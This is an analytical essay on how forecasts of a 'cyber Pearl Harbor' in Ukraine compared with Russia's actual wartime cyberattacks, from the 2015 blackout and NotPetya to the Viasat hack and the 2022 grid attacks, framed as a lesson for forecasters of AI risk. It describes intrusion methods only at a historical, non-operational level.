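# Why predictions of catastrophic wartime cyberattacks on Ukraine missed, and what forecasters of AI risk can learn from it

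## What is a catastrophic wartime cyberattack, and why was one expected in Ukraine?

Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. In the weeks before, many Western officials and analysts expected cyberattacks severe enough to black out Ukrainian cities, cut the country's communications or break its will to fight. Russia did launch an unusually large number of destructive cyberattacks, but their effect was small compared with that of its missiles and artillery. A year and a half into the war, experts still disagreed about how to describe what had happened. In *Assessing Russian Cyber and Information Warfare in Ukraine*, Jaclyn Kerr (2023) collected verdicts that ranged from "the world's first full-scale cyberwar" to the "dog that didn't bark".

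People who forecast AI risk study the episode because they face a similar problem of estimating how much harm will follow from a technical ability that clearly exists but that nobody has yet used at full scale. Ukraine is a rare case in which such forecasts could be checked against a real war with a capable attacker, and the harm was smaller than many experts had expected.

### Kinds of attack

A disruptive or destructive cyberattack stops, damages or erases computer systems. Spying often starts with the same kind of break-in, but the spy wants them to keep running.

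The mildest kind of disruption is a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which thousands of machines send requests to a website at once so that ordinary visitors cannot get through. The attacker never enters the victim's network, and the site comes back when the traffic stops or someone filters it out.

A wiper, which is malicious software that erases data, does more lasting harm because the infected machines stop working and the owner has to rebuild or replace them. In *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack*, a speech he gave as US Secretary of Defense, Leon Panetta (2012) described Shamoon, a wiper that had ruined more than 30,000 computers at the Saudi state oil company two months earlier.

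Attacks on industrial control systems target the computers that run physical equipment, such as substations, pumps and boilers. They can cause blackouts and, in principle, break machinery. Engineers at the Idaho National Laboratory demonstrated such damage in 2007 by destroying a diesel generator in a simulated cyberattack. According to the Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security (2016), wide public attention to the danger began with that experiment.

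### The steps of a destructive attack

An attacker who wants to damage a system from the inside has to get into it, learn how it works, plant the damaging tools and set them off. The victim may then recover quickly or slowly. The best-documented example is the attack that cut power in parts of Ukraine on 23 December 2015. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security training institute SANS and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC, reconstructed it step by step.

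The attackers emailed Word and Excel files to office staff at the power companies. A pop-up in each file urged the reader to switch on macros, small programs that run inside a document. Anyone who agreed installed BlackEnergy 3, a program that gave the attackers access to the office network without requiring a secret flaw in the software.

The attackers took much longer to learn the system. They stole passwords, used them to cross from the office network into the one that controlled the substations, and studied what they found there. SANS and E-ISAC estimated that the attackers had at least six months for this, and judged that patient reconnaissance, more than any of their tools, was their greatest strength.

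They then put in place a wiper, corrupted firmware for the devices that relay commands to the substations, and a timed shutdown of some of the companies' own backup power supplies. On the day of the attack, people at remote computers caused the blackout by taking over the operators' controls and opening the circuit breakers. They struck three companies within 30 minutes of one another, according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Malware had given them access, and the wiper and corrupted firmware served to slow the repair. Thousands of bogus calls also jammed one company's call centre, so customers could not report outages.

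The severity of such an attack depends heavily on how quickly the victims recover. The Ukrainian companies switched to manual control and restored power within about six hours. Repairing the control systems took longer. All three companies were still running their networks under constraints when US investigators reported two months later.

### The "cyber Pearl Harbor"

People feared something far worse before any of these attacks took place. In 1993 John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt published "Cyberwar Is Coming!", and over the next two decades strategists debated whether a surprise attack through computer networks could cripple a country as Japan had hoped to cripple the US Pacific Fleet in 1941. Panetta gave the best-known version of the idea in his 2012 speech. He warned that attackers could derail trains loaded with lethal chemicals, contaminate the water of major cities or shut down the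 power grid across large parts of the United States. In the worst case, they would combine several such attacks with a physical assault and disable military communications. Panetta called the result a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that would destroy property, kill people and paralyse the nation. He also used the speech to urge Congress to pass the Cybersecurity Act of 2012.

There is no agreed threshold at which a cyberattack becomes catastrophic. SANS and E-ISAC proposed measuring blackouts by the number of customers and the amount of equipment affected, and by the time to full restoration. For economic damage, the insurance scholars Martin Eling, Mauro Elvedi and Greg Falco treat a loss of 0.2 to 2% of a country's gross domestic product (GDP) as the point where an event becomes significant. Panetta's test was physical destruction and death. In a war, one would add military failure, meaning that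 an army cannot pass orders when it most needs to. Except perhaps on the economic measure, an attack would have to do great harm to qualify. A winter blackout lasting days or weeks across much of a country would qualify, as would a chemical release that killed people, but a defaced ministry website or a regional power cut that ended the same evening would not.

Some specialists thought Washington feared more than cyberattacks could technically do. Robert M. Lee, a former US Air Force cyberwarfare officer who helped investigate the 2015 blackout, told BuzzFeed News in *The New Handbook For Cyberwar Is Being Written By Russia* that the United States was "terrified" of an attack on the grid, but that many people did not understand what one could achieve.

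### Sandworm and the attacks of 2014 to 2017

Ukraine looked like the most likely place for a cyber Pearl Harbor. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and backed an armed revolt in eastern Ukraine. Over the next four years, hackers whom Western governments and researchers link to the Russian state attacked Ukrainian elections, power companies and businesses.

Most of the serious attacks came from one group, which researchers call Sandworm after references in its code to the science-fiction novel *Dune*. Several governments identify the group as Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, according to *APT44* (2024), a study by the Google-owned security firm Mandiant. MITRE ATT&CK's *Sandworm Team* dates the group's activity to at least 2009. In October 2020 a US grand jury indicted six officers of the unit over the Ukrainian blackouts and other operations, according to the U.S.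 Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*; the charges are accusations, not court findings. Researchers at the security company ESET judged that Sandworm was probably behind attacks on Poland's power system in December 2025, according to Vicens (2026), in *Russian military intelligence hackers likely behind December cyberattacks on Polish energy targets*.

The series began on 21 May 2014, four days before a presidential election, when hackers disabled computers at Ukraine's Central Election Commission. They had worked fast, since Ukraine had announced the election only in March, but they had overlooked the commission's backups. Staff restored the systems within a day, the vote went ahead on time and the count was unaffected. There is no clear proof that Sandworm was involved. Lennart Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), which draws on interviews in Ukraine, leaked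 documents and forensic reports, concludes that the GRU was most likely responsible. According to National Security Archive's *A Chronology of the Cyber Aspects of the War in Ukraine* (2023), the security company CrowdStrike instead named a group that it believed to be tied to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service.

The December 2015 blackout in Ukraine was the first publicly traced to a cyberattack. It cut power to about 225,000 customers in a country of more than 40 million people. By Maschmeyer's figures, it reduced Ukraine's daily electricity consumption by about 0.015% and took the attackers 19 months, counting from their first email. SANS and E-ISAC rated its effect on the national power system as low, but said the three affected companies probably saw it as high or critical.

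A year later Sandworm tried a more ambitious attack. Shortly before midnight on 17 December 2016 it shut down a transmission substation near Kyiv, this time using malware to do the switching. The malware, which researchers named Industroyer or CrashOverride, was the first found in use that could cause a blackout by sending commands directly to grid equipment. It could also attack protective relays, which disconnect a line before a fault can damage the machinery, so it could potentially have destroyed equipment that takes a long time to replace. The attack on the relays failed because they read network addresses in reverse order and the attackers had not noticed. Volodymyr Styran, a Ukrainian security expert, told Maschmeyer that the hackers were "just people" who had "screwed it up". Most of Kyiv was asleep during the blackout, and engineers restored the power in 75 minutes by switching to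 manual control.

NotPetya, in June 2017, did far more damage than either blackout, and it involved no control systems. Sandworm broke into the update server of M.E.Doc, an accounting program popular with Ukrainian businesses, and hid a wiper in a routine update that customers' computers installed automatically. The wiper activated on 27 June and spread by itself from each infected machine through any network it could reach. Victims saw a ransom demand, but no key existed to recover their files. One Ukrainian specialist who worked on the clean-up estimated the toll at 500,000 computers in Ukraine alone, extrapolating from the companies they had seen.

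NotPetya reached about 65 countries. A hospital group in Pennsylvania lost its cardiology, radiology and surgery systems for around a week. Fortune (2018) reported that the malware also hit Rosneft, Russia's state-controlled oil company, and that Moscow pointed to the infected Russian computers when it denied responsibility. ESET's researchers explained those infections more simply, saying that Sandworm had underestimated how far the malware would spread and that it "went out of control".

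The usual figure for the harm to Ukraine, half a percentage point of GDP, is often repeated but is not based on any published method. Tom Johansmeyer, in *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks*, traced it to a remark by Oleksandr Danyliuk, then Ukraine's finance minister, who offered up to 0.5% as the "boldest assumption". It is best treated as an upper limit, equal to about $560 million of an estimated $10 billion lost worldwide. For the damage inside Russia, Johansmeyer suggested perhaps $245 million in a 2026 article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, using a scaling factor he acknowledges is arbitrary.

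Sandworm followed NotPetya with BadRabbit in October 2017. BadRabbit used much of NotPetya's code, but victims had to install it by hand and could in principle get their data back. It hit about 200 targets, most of them in Russia.

### Growing menace or repeated disappointment

By the start of 2022, then, Ukraine had been through five well-studied operations in four years, and analysts drew opposite lessons from them.

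Those who saw a growing threat pointed to the attackers' increasing capabilities. The attackers opened circuit breakers by hand in 2015 but used a program to do it in 2016, and the industrial security firm Dragos calculated that similar malware aimed at several sites together could cause outages lasting a few days. NotPetya showed that one compromised software update could disrupt businesses across a whole economy. According to a later analysis quoted in the National Security Archive's chronology, the 2015 attack alone was a wake-up call for the US Department of Homeland Security, because the attackers had disabled three unconnected networks, each run somewhat differently, almost at once. Kerr finds Ukraine described throughout the Western literature as a "test bed", which implies that the real attacks were still to come. Many experts also assumed that Russia had been holding back while it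 was not openly at war. If so, Ukraine should expect an invasion to bring cyberattacks at least as damaging as those up to 2021.

Maschmeyer looked at results instead and found that the operations had achieved very little. The election took place, power was restored, and Ukraine kept moving towards the European Union, which Russia most wanted to prevent. The 2021 study rated the strategic value of four of the five operations as negligible, with NotPetya the only exception. In February 2022, Maschmeyer and the political scientist Nadiya Kostyuk downgraded NotPetya's value to "uncertain" in War on the Rocks' *There Is No Cyber 'Shock and Awe'*. They also reported statistical tests on thousands of smaller cyber and military operations from the heaviest fighting, between 2014 and 2016. Military action by one side reliably provoked military action by the other, but cyber operations had no significant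 correlation with events on the ground in either direction. They asked why anyone would expect a different outcome from an invasion, when the same hackers would be using the same skills against the same sort of targets.

Much of this disagreement was about whether to judge the attackers by what they could have done or by what they did. The failed attack on the relays near Kyiv could support either view. People worried about the next attack could argue that Sandworm had been one correctable mistake away from wrecking equipment in the capital's grid. Maschmeyer saw the mistake as typical of people who must secretly operate complicated machinery that somebody else designed, and he expected a different mistake in the next attempt. Five operations were too few to decide between these views, and Russia had carried out none of them during a full-scale invasion. Anyone forecasting the cyber side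 of the war in early 2022 had to guess how much difference an invasion would make.

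## What exactly was forecast before the invasion, and who disagreed?

Officials, scholars and journalists made that guess in public between December 2021 and 24 February 2022. Later accounts often merge their guesses into a single failed prediction. Sherman (2025), in *Confronting Russia’s Cyber Power*, recalled that many Western observers had expected "all-out cyberattacks", including a "kill strike" that would plunge Ukraine into darkness at once, but added that some predictions were more measured. The predictions in the original articles and briefings vary widely in content and confidence.

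A forecast is a claim about what will happen, or how likely it is, and it can turn out to be wrong. A warning is a claim that an event could happen and would be bad enough to prepare for. It can be sound even if the event never comes, just as it makes sense to insure a house that never burns down. A worst case is the most harmful outcome somebody can imagine, with no claim about its likelihood. Most of the forecasts about Ukraine were conditional, since they described what Russia would do if it invaded, which it then did.

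### Cyberattacks in place of an invasion

In December 2021 the New York Times reported that the United States and Britain had sent cyberwarfare experts to Ukraine. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's version of the story, *US, UK helping Ukraine prep for Russian cyberstrike*, the two governments thought President Vladimir Putin's next move might be cyberattacks on the electric grid, banks and other critical systems rather than an invasion by the 175,000 troops massing on the border.

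Kerr explains the reasons for this fear. Parts of Ukraine's grid dated from Soviet times and still ran on old software or Russian components. Russian hackers had been exploiting its weaknesses for years and, in a phrase Kerr quotes from the Times, "understand every linkage in the design". If Russia cut the power in cold weather and attacked the banks while spreading disinformation, it might cause enough panic to bring down President Volodymyr Zelensky's government, or at least create a pretext for invading. *Putin’s options extend well beyond invasion*, a January 2022 opinion article in The Hill, relayed a warning from US military and intelligence officials that the most dangerous escalation was likely to come in cyberspace.

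Maschmeyer and Kostyuk asked why Russia had gone to the trouble and expense of mobilising its troops if cyberattacks were so effective. In *Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly in Russia’s Invasion* (2022), Kostyuk and Erik Gartzke later placed the dispute in a longer debate among scholars over whether cyber operations will replace conventional fighting or accompany it. Once Russian troops crossed the border, the only open question for this war was how much cyberattacks would add to the fighting.

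### "Shock and awe"

William Courtney, a former US ambassador to Georgia and Kazakhstan, and Peter Wilson, a defence researcher, both of the RAND Corporation, wrote the most quoted forecast of a combined attack. They wrote in *Expect ‘shock and awe’ if Russia invades Ukraine*, published in The Hill in December 2021, that Russia would "likely employ massive cyber and electronic warfare tools" together with long-range precision-guided weapons. The aim, they thought, would be to create "shock and awe" so that Ukraine's defences or will to fight would collapse.

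Courtney and Wilson forecast that Russia would make heavy use of cyber tools alongside missiles to try to break Ukraine's will, but they thought it might well fail. They compared the aim to "wishful Soviet thinking" early in the war in Afghanistan and to American hopes early in the war in Iraq, and described how badly Russia could suffer if Ukraine did not break. Most of their article is about which weapons the West should send. But when Maschmeyer and Kostyuk quoted the forecast two months later, they left out the precision weapons, and Sherman wrote that Russia was expected to break Ukraine's will "through digital means".

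### The opening salvo

Jason Healey, a Columbia University researcher who had helped set up the US military's first cyber command in 1998, gave the fullest argument for expecting something new. In *Preparing for Inevitable Cyber Surprise*, published in War on the Rocks on 12 January 2022, he wrote that if Russia attacked, "the opening salvo is likely to be with offensive cyber capabilities".

Part of Healey's argument was that governments have reasons to use cyberattacks early in a war. Cyberattacks depend on deception, and defenders can close a weakness once they know about it. An attacker has a good chance of achieving surprise because governments cannot count a rival's cyber weapons as they can count tanks near a border. A sudden strike can also disorient the victim when it most needs to respond.

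Healey also argued that the historical record was misleading because it came from the relatively peaceful decades since the Cold War. No government had yet carried out a crippling cyberattack, and many scholars had concluded that states use computer networks mainly to spy on and subvert one another. But a government fighting for a core national interest or its survival might take risks it had refused in calmer times. Healey called it "a very 1914 kind of argument" to assume that no state would burn down the internet to hurt a hated rival. Computers now also controlled pipelines, dams and power grids, so an attack could do more kinds of damage.

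Healey based his example on a Russian espionage operation discovered about a year earlier. The spies had hidden malicious code in network-management software from the company SolarWinds. About 18,000 organisations had downloaded it, and the spies were actively exploiting about 110 of them. Healey asked readers to suppose that nobody had found the code, and that Russia used it to wipe the data of all 18,000 just after Putin gave a speech telling Washington to back down over Ukraine. The shock might make the United States back down, or at least keep its government too busy to help Ukraine in time. Healey acknowledged that this went against almost all academic research on coercion. He offered it as a scenario to plan against and gave no probability for it.

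Healey's forecast was about the order of events. Healey wrote that cyber surprises "need not be devastating" and that attacks without careful intelligence, planning and testing were likely to "flop" or spread out of control. Healey was right about the timing. In *Putin's invasion of Ukraine didn't rely on cyberwarfare*, Lonergan, Lonergan and colleagues (2022) noted that on 23 February, the day before the invasion, denial-of-service attacks hit Ukraine and researchers discovered a wiper called HermeticWiper on Ukrainian commercial and government systems. They also quoted a bolder remark by Healey, that this would be the first time a state with real capabilities was "willing to take risks and put it all on the line". That claim about how much Russia would commit is much harder to check, because outsiders do not know what Russia kept in reserve.

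Other commentators made stronger predictions about timing. Good Authority's *What do Russia’s cyber moves mean for the Ukraine crisis* quotes a warning that all military action in Eastern Europe "will be preceded by a cyber pulse". The article itself warns that missing a real sign of invasion could let Putin prevail, but that mistaking an ambiguous intrusion for one could escalate the crisis needlessly.

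### Headlines, an index and war games

On 28 January 2022 Politico published a report by Maggie Miller under a headline that a Russian invasion "could redefine cyber warfare". According to Maschmeyer and Kostyuk, Miller suggested that military escalation would finally bring "a true cyberwar", in which Russia could take down the power grid or use disinformation to undermine the government in Kyiv. They objected that Miller simply assumed an invasion would change the role of cyber operations, whereas Healey had at least argued that it would. Both the headline and the passage about the grid used "could", so Politico was describing a possibility rather than forecasting it.

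The Cyber Attack Predictive Index, an online database built at Johns Hopkins University, looked more like a formal forecast. It ranks pairs of countries by how likely one is to launch a cyberattack on the other. *New website predicts likelihood of cyberattacks between nations* (Donovan, 2020) reported that, at its launch in October 2020, the index ranked a Russian attack on Ukraine first, with an "extremely high likelihood", and a US attack on Iran second. On 15 February 2022 the university announced that Russia and Ukraine had reached the top of the scale. This was a safe prediction, given Russia's record in Ukraine. Because the pair already ranked first more than a year before the crisis, readers could learn little from the index about how much worse an invasion would make things. The likelihood of an attack also doesn't show how much damage it would do.

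The most dramatic scenarios came from tabletop exercises, in which officials or experts talk through their responses to an invented crisis. Kerr quotes a New York Times report of 28 February 2022 that most early exercises about a Russian invasion "started with overwhelming cyberattacks", which took out Ukraine's internet and perhaps its power grid. These openings are evidence of what planners thought plausible, especially if most of them chose such openings independently, but they are not forecasts, because people who design exercises choose hard openings to test the players. The White House held two exercises, one with Cabinet officials, and drew up a plan for the first two weeks of an invasion, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Political Wire's *White House Prepares Possible Response to Russia* (2022). These may not be among the exercises described in the Times report.

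Lawfare's *What To Expect With Cyber Surprise* collected worst cases that its author had requested from colleagues in information security. They suggested that Ukraine's computerised weapons might fail to fire, a faked video might show Zelensky abdicating, Putin might punish Lithuania for supporting Ukraine, and an attack might disrupt the supply of vaccines during the pandemic. The author called all this "rank speculation" and said that nobody could tell what would happen next, so it would be unfair to count any of these ideas as a failed prediction.

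### What officials warned of

US officials' statements were more careful than the surrounding news coverage. On 18 February, six days before the invasion, Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser for cyber, told reporters that Russian hackers had probably broken into Ukrainian government, military and infrastructure networks, both to spy and to prepare for disruptive attacks (White House, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki*, 2022). She blamed the GRU for that week's denial-of-service attacks on Ukraine's defence ministry and state-owned banks. She said these attacks had limited impact but were consistent with groundwork for more disruptive ones.

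A reporter then asked whether Russia was likely to try to cut Ukraine's power again. Neuberger began, "we would expect, based on prior activity", broke off to stress that diplomacy came first, and ended by saying that the United States was helping Ukraine prepare for "potential destructive or destabilizing activity". She never said that Russia would attack the grid. Earlier in the briefing she had said that if Russia invaded, "we may see" further destabilising or destructive attacks. Because she said "may", even a complete absence of attacks would not quite refute that statement, though any such attack would confirm it.

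Officials were equally careful about attacks on the United States. Industrial Cyber's *CISA issues ‘Shields Up’ alert warning of potential Russian hacking attempts* quotes the February advisory, in which CISA listed no specific credible threat to the country but urged readers to keep in mind that Russia might escalate in ways that affected others. Neuberger said much the same.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) came closest to making a proper forecast. In a brief of 23 January, *Warning of Potential for Cyber Attacks Targeting the United States* (2022), its analysts judged that Russia "would consider" a cyberattack on the United States if it thought the Western response to an invasion threatened its long-term security. They also judged that Russia's threshold for a disruptive or destructive attack there "probably remains very high", which the title doesn't reflect. They held both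 judgements with medium confidence.

The DHS analysts judged the threshold to be high because Russia had not launched such attacks on the United States during earlier disputes over aid to Ukraine, sanctions and NATO deployments. None of those disputes had been a major war, so this was the kind of inference Healey had criticised eleven days before.

Private analysts were more alarmed about spillover. On the day of the invasion, the chief risk officer of a US cyber risk ratings firm called the risk "high and rising" (Meyer 2022, *Russian cyberattacks could soon strike the West, analysts say*). The statement had no probability or time limit, so no outcome could prove it wrong.

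### The dissent and the middle ground

Maschmeyer and Kostyuk published the clearest dissent on 8 February. They predicted that cyber operations would "remain of secondary importance and at best provide marginal gains to Russia". They expected Russia to keep relying mainly on military force and called the chance of a cyber strike big enough to replace it "vanishingly small". They thought cyberattacks in support of the army were more likely, but would bring mainly tactical advantages, such as disrupting communications or helping to find targets. In their view, the main cyber danger was an accident in which malware spread beyond its target, as NotPetya had.

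Maschmeyer and Kostyuk pointed to the poor record of earlier attacks. They also argued that hackers can seldom be fast, powerful and in control at once, and that war makes this harder because an army needs effects at short notice. In mid-January, hackers had defaced about 70 Ukrainian government websites, apparently through a flaw in Log4j, a common software component, that had become public only weeks before. WhisperGate, a wiper found at about the same time, was cruder than NotPetya. Maschmeyer and Kostyuk took the defacements and the wiper as signs of opportunism and short-term planning, though they allowed that hackers who had prepared for longer could do more damage.

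That evidence was weaker than it looked. An attacker who has spent a year preparing tries to stay hidden until the day of the attack, so the intrusions that defenders find may be the careless ones. Healey's SolarWinds scenario depended on this possibility, and ten days after Maschmeyer and Kostyuk's article, Neuberger said that Russia had probably prepared positions inside Ukrainian infrastructure. Maschmeyer and Kostyuk had a better answer to Healey's point about peacetime, because their statistical tests used data from real fighting, when Russia already had reason to support its allies on the battlefield, though that war was much smaller than the 2022 invasion. Their forecast held up well, since Russia's cyber operations apparently had little military impact, according to *Russia’s Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine* (Bateman 2022).

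Other specialists took intermediate positions. In a January interview with The Record, *Why this threat intelligence expert believes cyberattacks aren’t Ukraine’s biggest concern*, CrowdStrike co-founder Dmitri Alperovitch put the chance of an invasion within two to three weeks at 95%. The invasion came later than that. He said cyber would "at best play a supporting role", because Putin could impose his will on Kyiv only with ground forces. He expected hackers to gather intelligence for the army and thought they might disrupt a few military targets, banks or television stations.

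Alperovitch made one of the few specific forecasts. He predicted that Russia would not launch a significant cyberattack on the power grid, except perhaps in the first hours before the air strikes, because it had other ways to turn off the power. This forecast was about Russia's priorities and did not depend on its hackers being weak. He thought Ukraine's defences had improved a great deal, but that people under bombardment would not be able to "withstand an onslaught either kinetic or cyber". A forecaster could therefore expect cyberattacks to matter little and still overestimate their effect on Ukraine.

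A cyber intelligence professional writing in The Cipher Brief's *The Ukraine Cyber Crisis* was more worried about attacks on the West but expected no greater effect from them. The author believed that Russia felt free to use its most aggressive tools against Western countries, and that sanctions would raise the risk. But the author thought the real target of such attacks was people's perceptions, and wrote that "the bang is often worse than the blast". RANE's *In Ukraine, a Massive Hack Fuels Fears of Russian Cyberattacks* (2022), a risk consultancy's assessment of 19 January, predicted only that cyberattacks would remain a critical part of Russia's campaign.

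### What each claim predicted

The table sorts the main claims by what they were about. Some authors appear more than once because they predicted several things.

| Subject | Claim | Kind of statement | Could anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks would occur | Johns Hopkins index, October 2020: a Russian cyberattack on Ukraine is extremely likely (Donovan) | Forecast | Yes, but easy to satisfy |
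| Attacks would occur | Courtney and Wilson, December 2021: Russia would likely use "massive" cyber and electronic tools, with missiles | Forecast | Partly; "massive" had no measure |
| Attacks would occur | RANE, 19 January: cyberattacks would remain a critical part of the campaign | Forecast | Partly; "critical" had no measure |
| Attacks would occur | Neuberger, 18 February: destructive attacks may accompany an invasion | Warning | Only if attacks came |
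| Timing | US and British officials, December 2021: the next move may be cyberattacks, not an invasion | Warning | Partly; "may" left room for either |
| Timing | Healey, 12 January: the opening salvo would likely be cyber | Forecast | Yes; it was right |
| Physical effect | Tabletop exercises: Ukraine loses the internet and perhaps the grid | Exercise scenario | Not a prediction |
| Physical effect | Alperovitch, January: no significant cyberattack on the grid, except perhaps in the first hours | Forecast | Yes, given a definition of "significant" |
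| Physical effect | Miller in Politico, 28 January: Russia could take down the grid | Warning | No; it gave only a possibility |
| Physical effect | Lawfare: Ukraine's weapons might not fire | Worst case | Not a prediction |
| Strategic effect | Courtney and Wilson, December 2021: Russia would aim to make Ukraine's defences or will collapse | Forecast of an aim | Only with evidence of Russian plans |
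| Strategic effect | Healey, 12 January: a mass wiping attack might make Washington back down | Scenario | Not a prediction |
| Strategic effect | Alperovitch, January: a supporting role at best | Forecast | Yes, by judgement |
| Strategic effect | Maschmeyer and Kostyuk, 8 February: marginal gains at best | Forecast | Yes, by judgement |
| Spread to NATO countries | DHS, 23 January: Russia would consider attacking the United States | Warning | Hardly; it concerned Russian thinking |
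| Spread to NATO countries | DHS, 23 January: Russia's threshold for doing so was probably very high | Forecast | Partly; an attack would count against it |
| Spread to NATO countries | Maschmeyer and Kostyuk, 8 February: accidental spread would be the main cyber threat | Forecast | Yes, by comparing incidents |

Most of the people who made firm predictions about physical or strategic effects expected little. The alarming claims about blackouts and collapse were presented as possibilities, exercise scenarios or statements of what Russia wanted. Nobody in the table said how many Ukrainians would lose power, or for how long, so people could still have argued about who was right even after a severe regional blackout. Alperovitch gave the only numerical probability in the table, 95%, and it was for the invasion itself. For probabilities of cyberattacks, one has to turn to forecasting platforms.

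## What did Russia's cyberattacks do?

The WhisperGate wiper damaged a limited number of Ukrainian systems in January 2022, but the main wave of destructive cyberattacks began on 23 February, the day before Russian troops crossed the border. The attacks peaked in the first week and then became much rarer. The attack that affected the most people came almost two years into the war.

Nearly everything outsiders know about these attacks comes from the victims, from the Ukrainian government, or from companies that sell cybersecurity. Bateman notes that Ukraine had good reason to appear to be coping, and that a hacked company may want to play down an embarrassing breach. He also notes that critics have accused Microsoft, which published many of the best figures, of overstating some of the threats.

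### The first day

On 23 February 2022 Sandworm released HermeticWiper, which Microsoft calls FoxBlade. Microsoft's *An overview of Russia's cyberattack activity in Ukraine* (2022) reports that it damaged roughly 300 computer systems in more than a dozen organisations, including government offices, banks, and energy and farming businesses. The attackers had put a lot of work into tailoring the wiper to each network. Once running, it quickly spread to every centrally managed machine in the organisation, but unlike NotPetya, it did not spread to other organisations.

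In the early hours of 24 February, as the invasion was starting, GRU hackers attacked KA-SAT, a satellite broadband network owned by the American company Viasat. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) describes two simultaneous attacks. In one, modems inside Ukraine flooded the network with traffic, which made it hard for other modems to stay connected. In the other, intruders had entered through a badly configured VPN appliance, a device that lets staff connect remotely, and reached the part of the network that manages customers' modems. They then sent ordinary management commands to a large number of modems at the same time, overwriting data the modems needed to connect. Within about 45 minutes, large numbers of modems across Europe had dropped off the network, and they did not try to reconnect.

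The attack cut off several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. According to Kerr, it affected more than 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. Raju and Saalman report in *Space attacks and cyberattacks in Ukraine* that it also affected emergency services in France. Viasat had largely stabilised the network within hours, but some modems were still offline more than two weeks later. A factory reset could restore them, but Viasat often found it quicker to send replacements and had shipped nearly 30,000 by 30 March.

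Russia's purpose was almost certainly military, since Ukraine's army and police were Viasat customers. It is less clear whether the attack disrupted the army's communications. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, at first described "a really huge loss in communications in the very beginning of war", which many people took to mean military communications. A spokeswoman for Zhora's agency then said it had no information that the army's communications had got worse. Zhora later said that the army used Viasat only as a backup and that its main landlines had kept working.

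Commanders who defended Kyiv remember a much worse situation. Bateman quotes several who said that Russia completely jammed their communications and satellite networks in the first days and weeks, which grounded their drones and left officers with no link to front-line soldiers. They blamed jamming and did not mention Viasat, but troops under fire may not have known why a connection had failed. Bateman therefore thinks it plausible, though unconfirmed, that the hack further disrupted their communications. Matthias Schulze and Mika Kerttunen, in a 2023 paper for the German research institute SWP, conclude that the hack did not hamper Ukrainian command and control, but they acknowledge that Ukraine has an interest in playing down its effects.

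### Counting the attacks

Counts of Russian cyberattacks in 2022 range from five to more than a thousand, depending on what they include and the period they cover.

| Who counted | What counted as one | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant, cited by Bateman | A destructive attack, however many organisations it hit | First week of the war | 5 |
| Microsoft | An organisation where attackers destroyed data | 23 February to 8 April | 37 |
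| Ukrainian government, cited by Bateman | An operation that made systems unavailable | First four months | 56 |
| Microsoft | Any step it observed, from preparing tools to destroying data | December 2021 to March 2022 | 237 |
| Ukraine's computer emergency response team, cited by SWP | Any cyberattack | First six months | 1,123 |

The larger totals consist mostly of spying and preparation. Over one four-month period, the Ukrainian government counted 242 operations to gather information and 56 disruptive ones.

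Destructive attacks were most frequent at the start of the war. Microsoft counted 22 organisations hit in the first week of the war and 15 over roughly the next five weeks, about three a week. The rate had fallen to one a week by mid-April and stayed there until late June. Microsoft saw almost no wipers in August and September, then a small rise in October. Mandiant's figures show the same pattern, with only one attack from June to September.

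Even one a week is a lot by peacetime standards. Bateman compares the total with the security company Talos's list of important wiper incidents worldwide from 2012 to 2018, which has eight entries. Microsoft's *Defending Ukraine* (June 2022) reported attempts to use eight destructive programs against 48 Ukrainian organisations in four months. Russian hackers kept writing new programs, and by March 2023, according to Kerr, they had used nine new families of wiper and two of ransomware against more than 100 organisations.

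The victims' losses are much harder to establish. Microsoft found that the attacks up to early April had permanently destroyed files on hundreds of systems in dozens of organisations. More than 40% of the attacks targeted critical infrastructure, and 32% affected government bodies. Yet Microsoft judged that the operational impact was limited. Yurii Shchyhol, the head of Ukraine's cybersecurity agency, went further in July and claimed that no attack since the invasion had destroyed any database, which is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's findings. Few victims have been named, so outsiders cannot check how long most of them took to recover.

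### Internet providers

Attacks on telecoms companies had publicly visible effects. Hackers attacked the internet provider Triolan on the day of the invasion and again on 9 March, when they reportedly reset key equipment to its factory settings. Each attack disrupted service for perhaps a day or two.

Later in March an attack on Ukrtelecom, the country's largest fixed-line operator, led to an 85% loss of connectivity. The company caused part of that loss itself when it restricted service to most households and businesses to keep the army and critical infrastructure online. Most service was back by the next day, and the government said military operations had not suffered.

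According to Bateman, by 1 May cyberattacks had caused five outages that each affected a provider's whole network, while missile strikes, shelling and wartime financial troubles had caused 21.

### The power grid

Russian hackers tried at least twice in 2022 to black out part of Ukraine, and succeeded once.

The more ambitious attempt failed. On 8 April Sandworm tried to cut off electricity in one region with Industroyer2, a more sophisticated version of the malware it had used near Kyiv in 2016. CyOTE's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2025), a study by a US programme for protecting industrial control systems, identifies the target as a regional energy provider. The hackers had been inside its network since February or earlier and had added wipers to make the power harder to restore. Zhora said they had meant to cut power to 1.5 to 2 million people. Ukrainian responders and the security company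 ESET caught the attack in progress. An early Ukrainian document said the hackers had briefly switched off nine substations, but Zhora withdrew that statement and said nobody had lost power.

In July the power company DTEK reported another failed attack, which it said was meant to destabilise its generation and distribution. Bateman's December 2022 study stated that no cyberattack was known to have cut power during the war. In April 2023, Schulze and Kerttunen still knew of only the April 2022 malware.

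Both studies were out of date without their authors knowing it, because Sandworm had caused a power outage on 10 October 2022. Proska, Wolfram and colleagues, who had investigated the incident for Mandiant, revealed it in *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* (2023) and traced the intrusion to June 2022 or earlier. The hackers reached a server that ran the software controlling the victim's substations, and may have had access to that software for up to three months. They then loaded a file that the server treated as an inserted CD and opened automatically. The file started a program that came with the control software, and the program sent commands that probably opened the circuit breakers.

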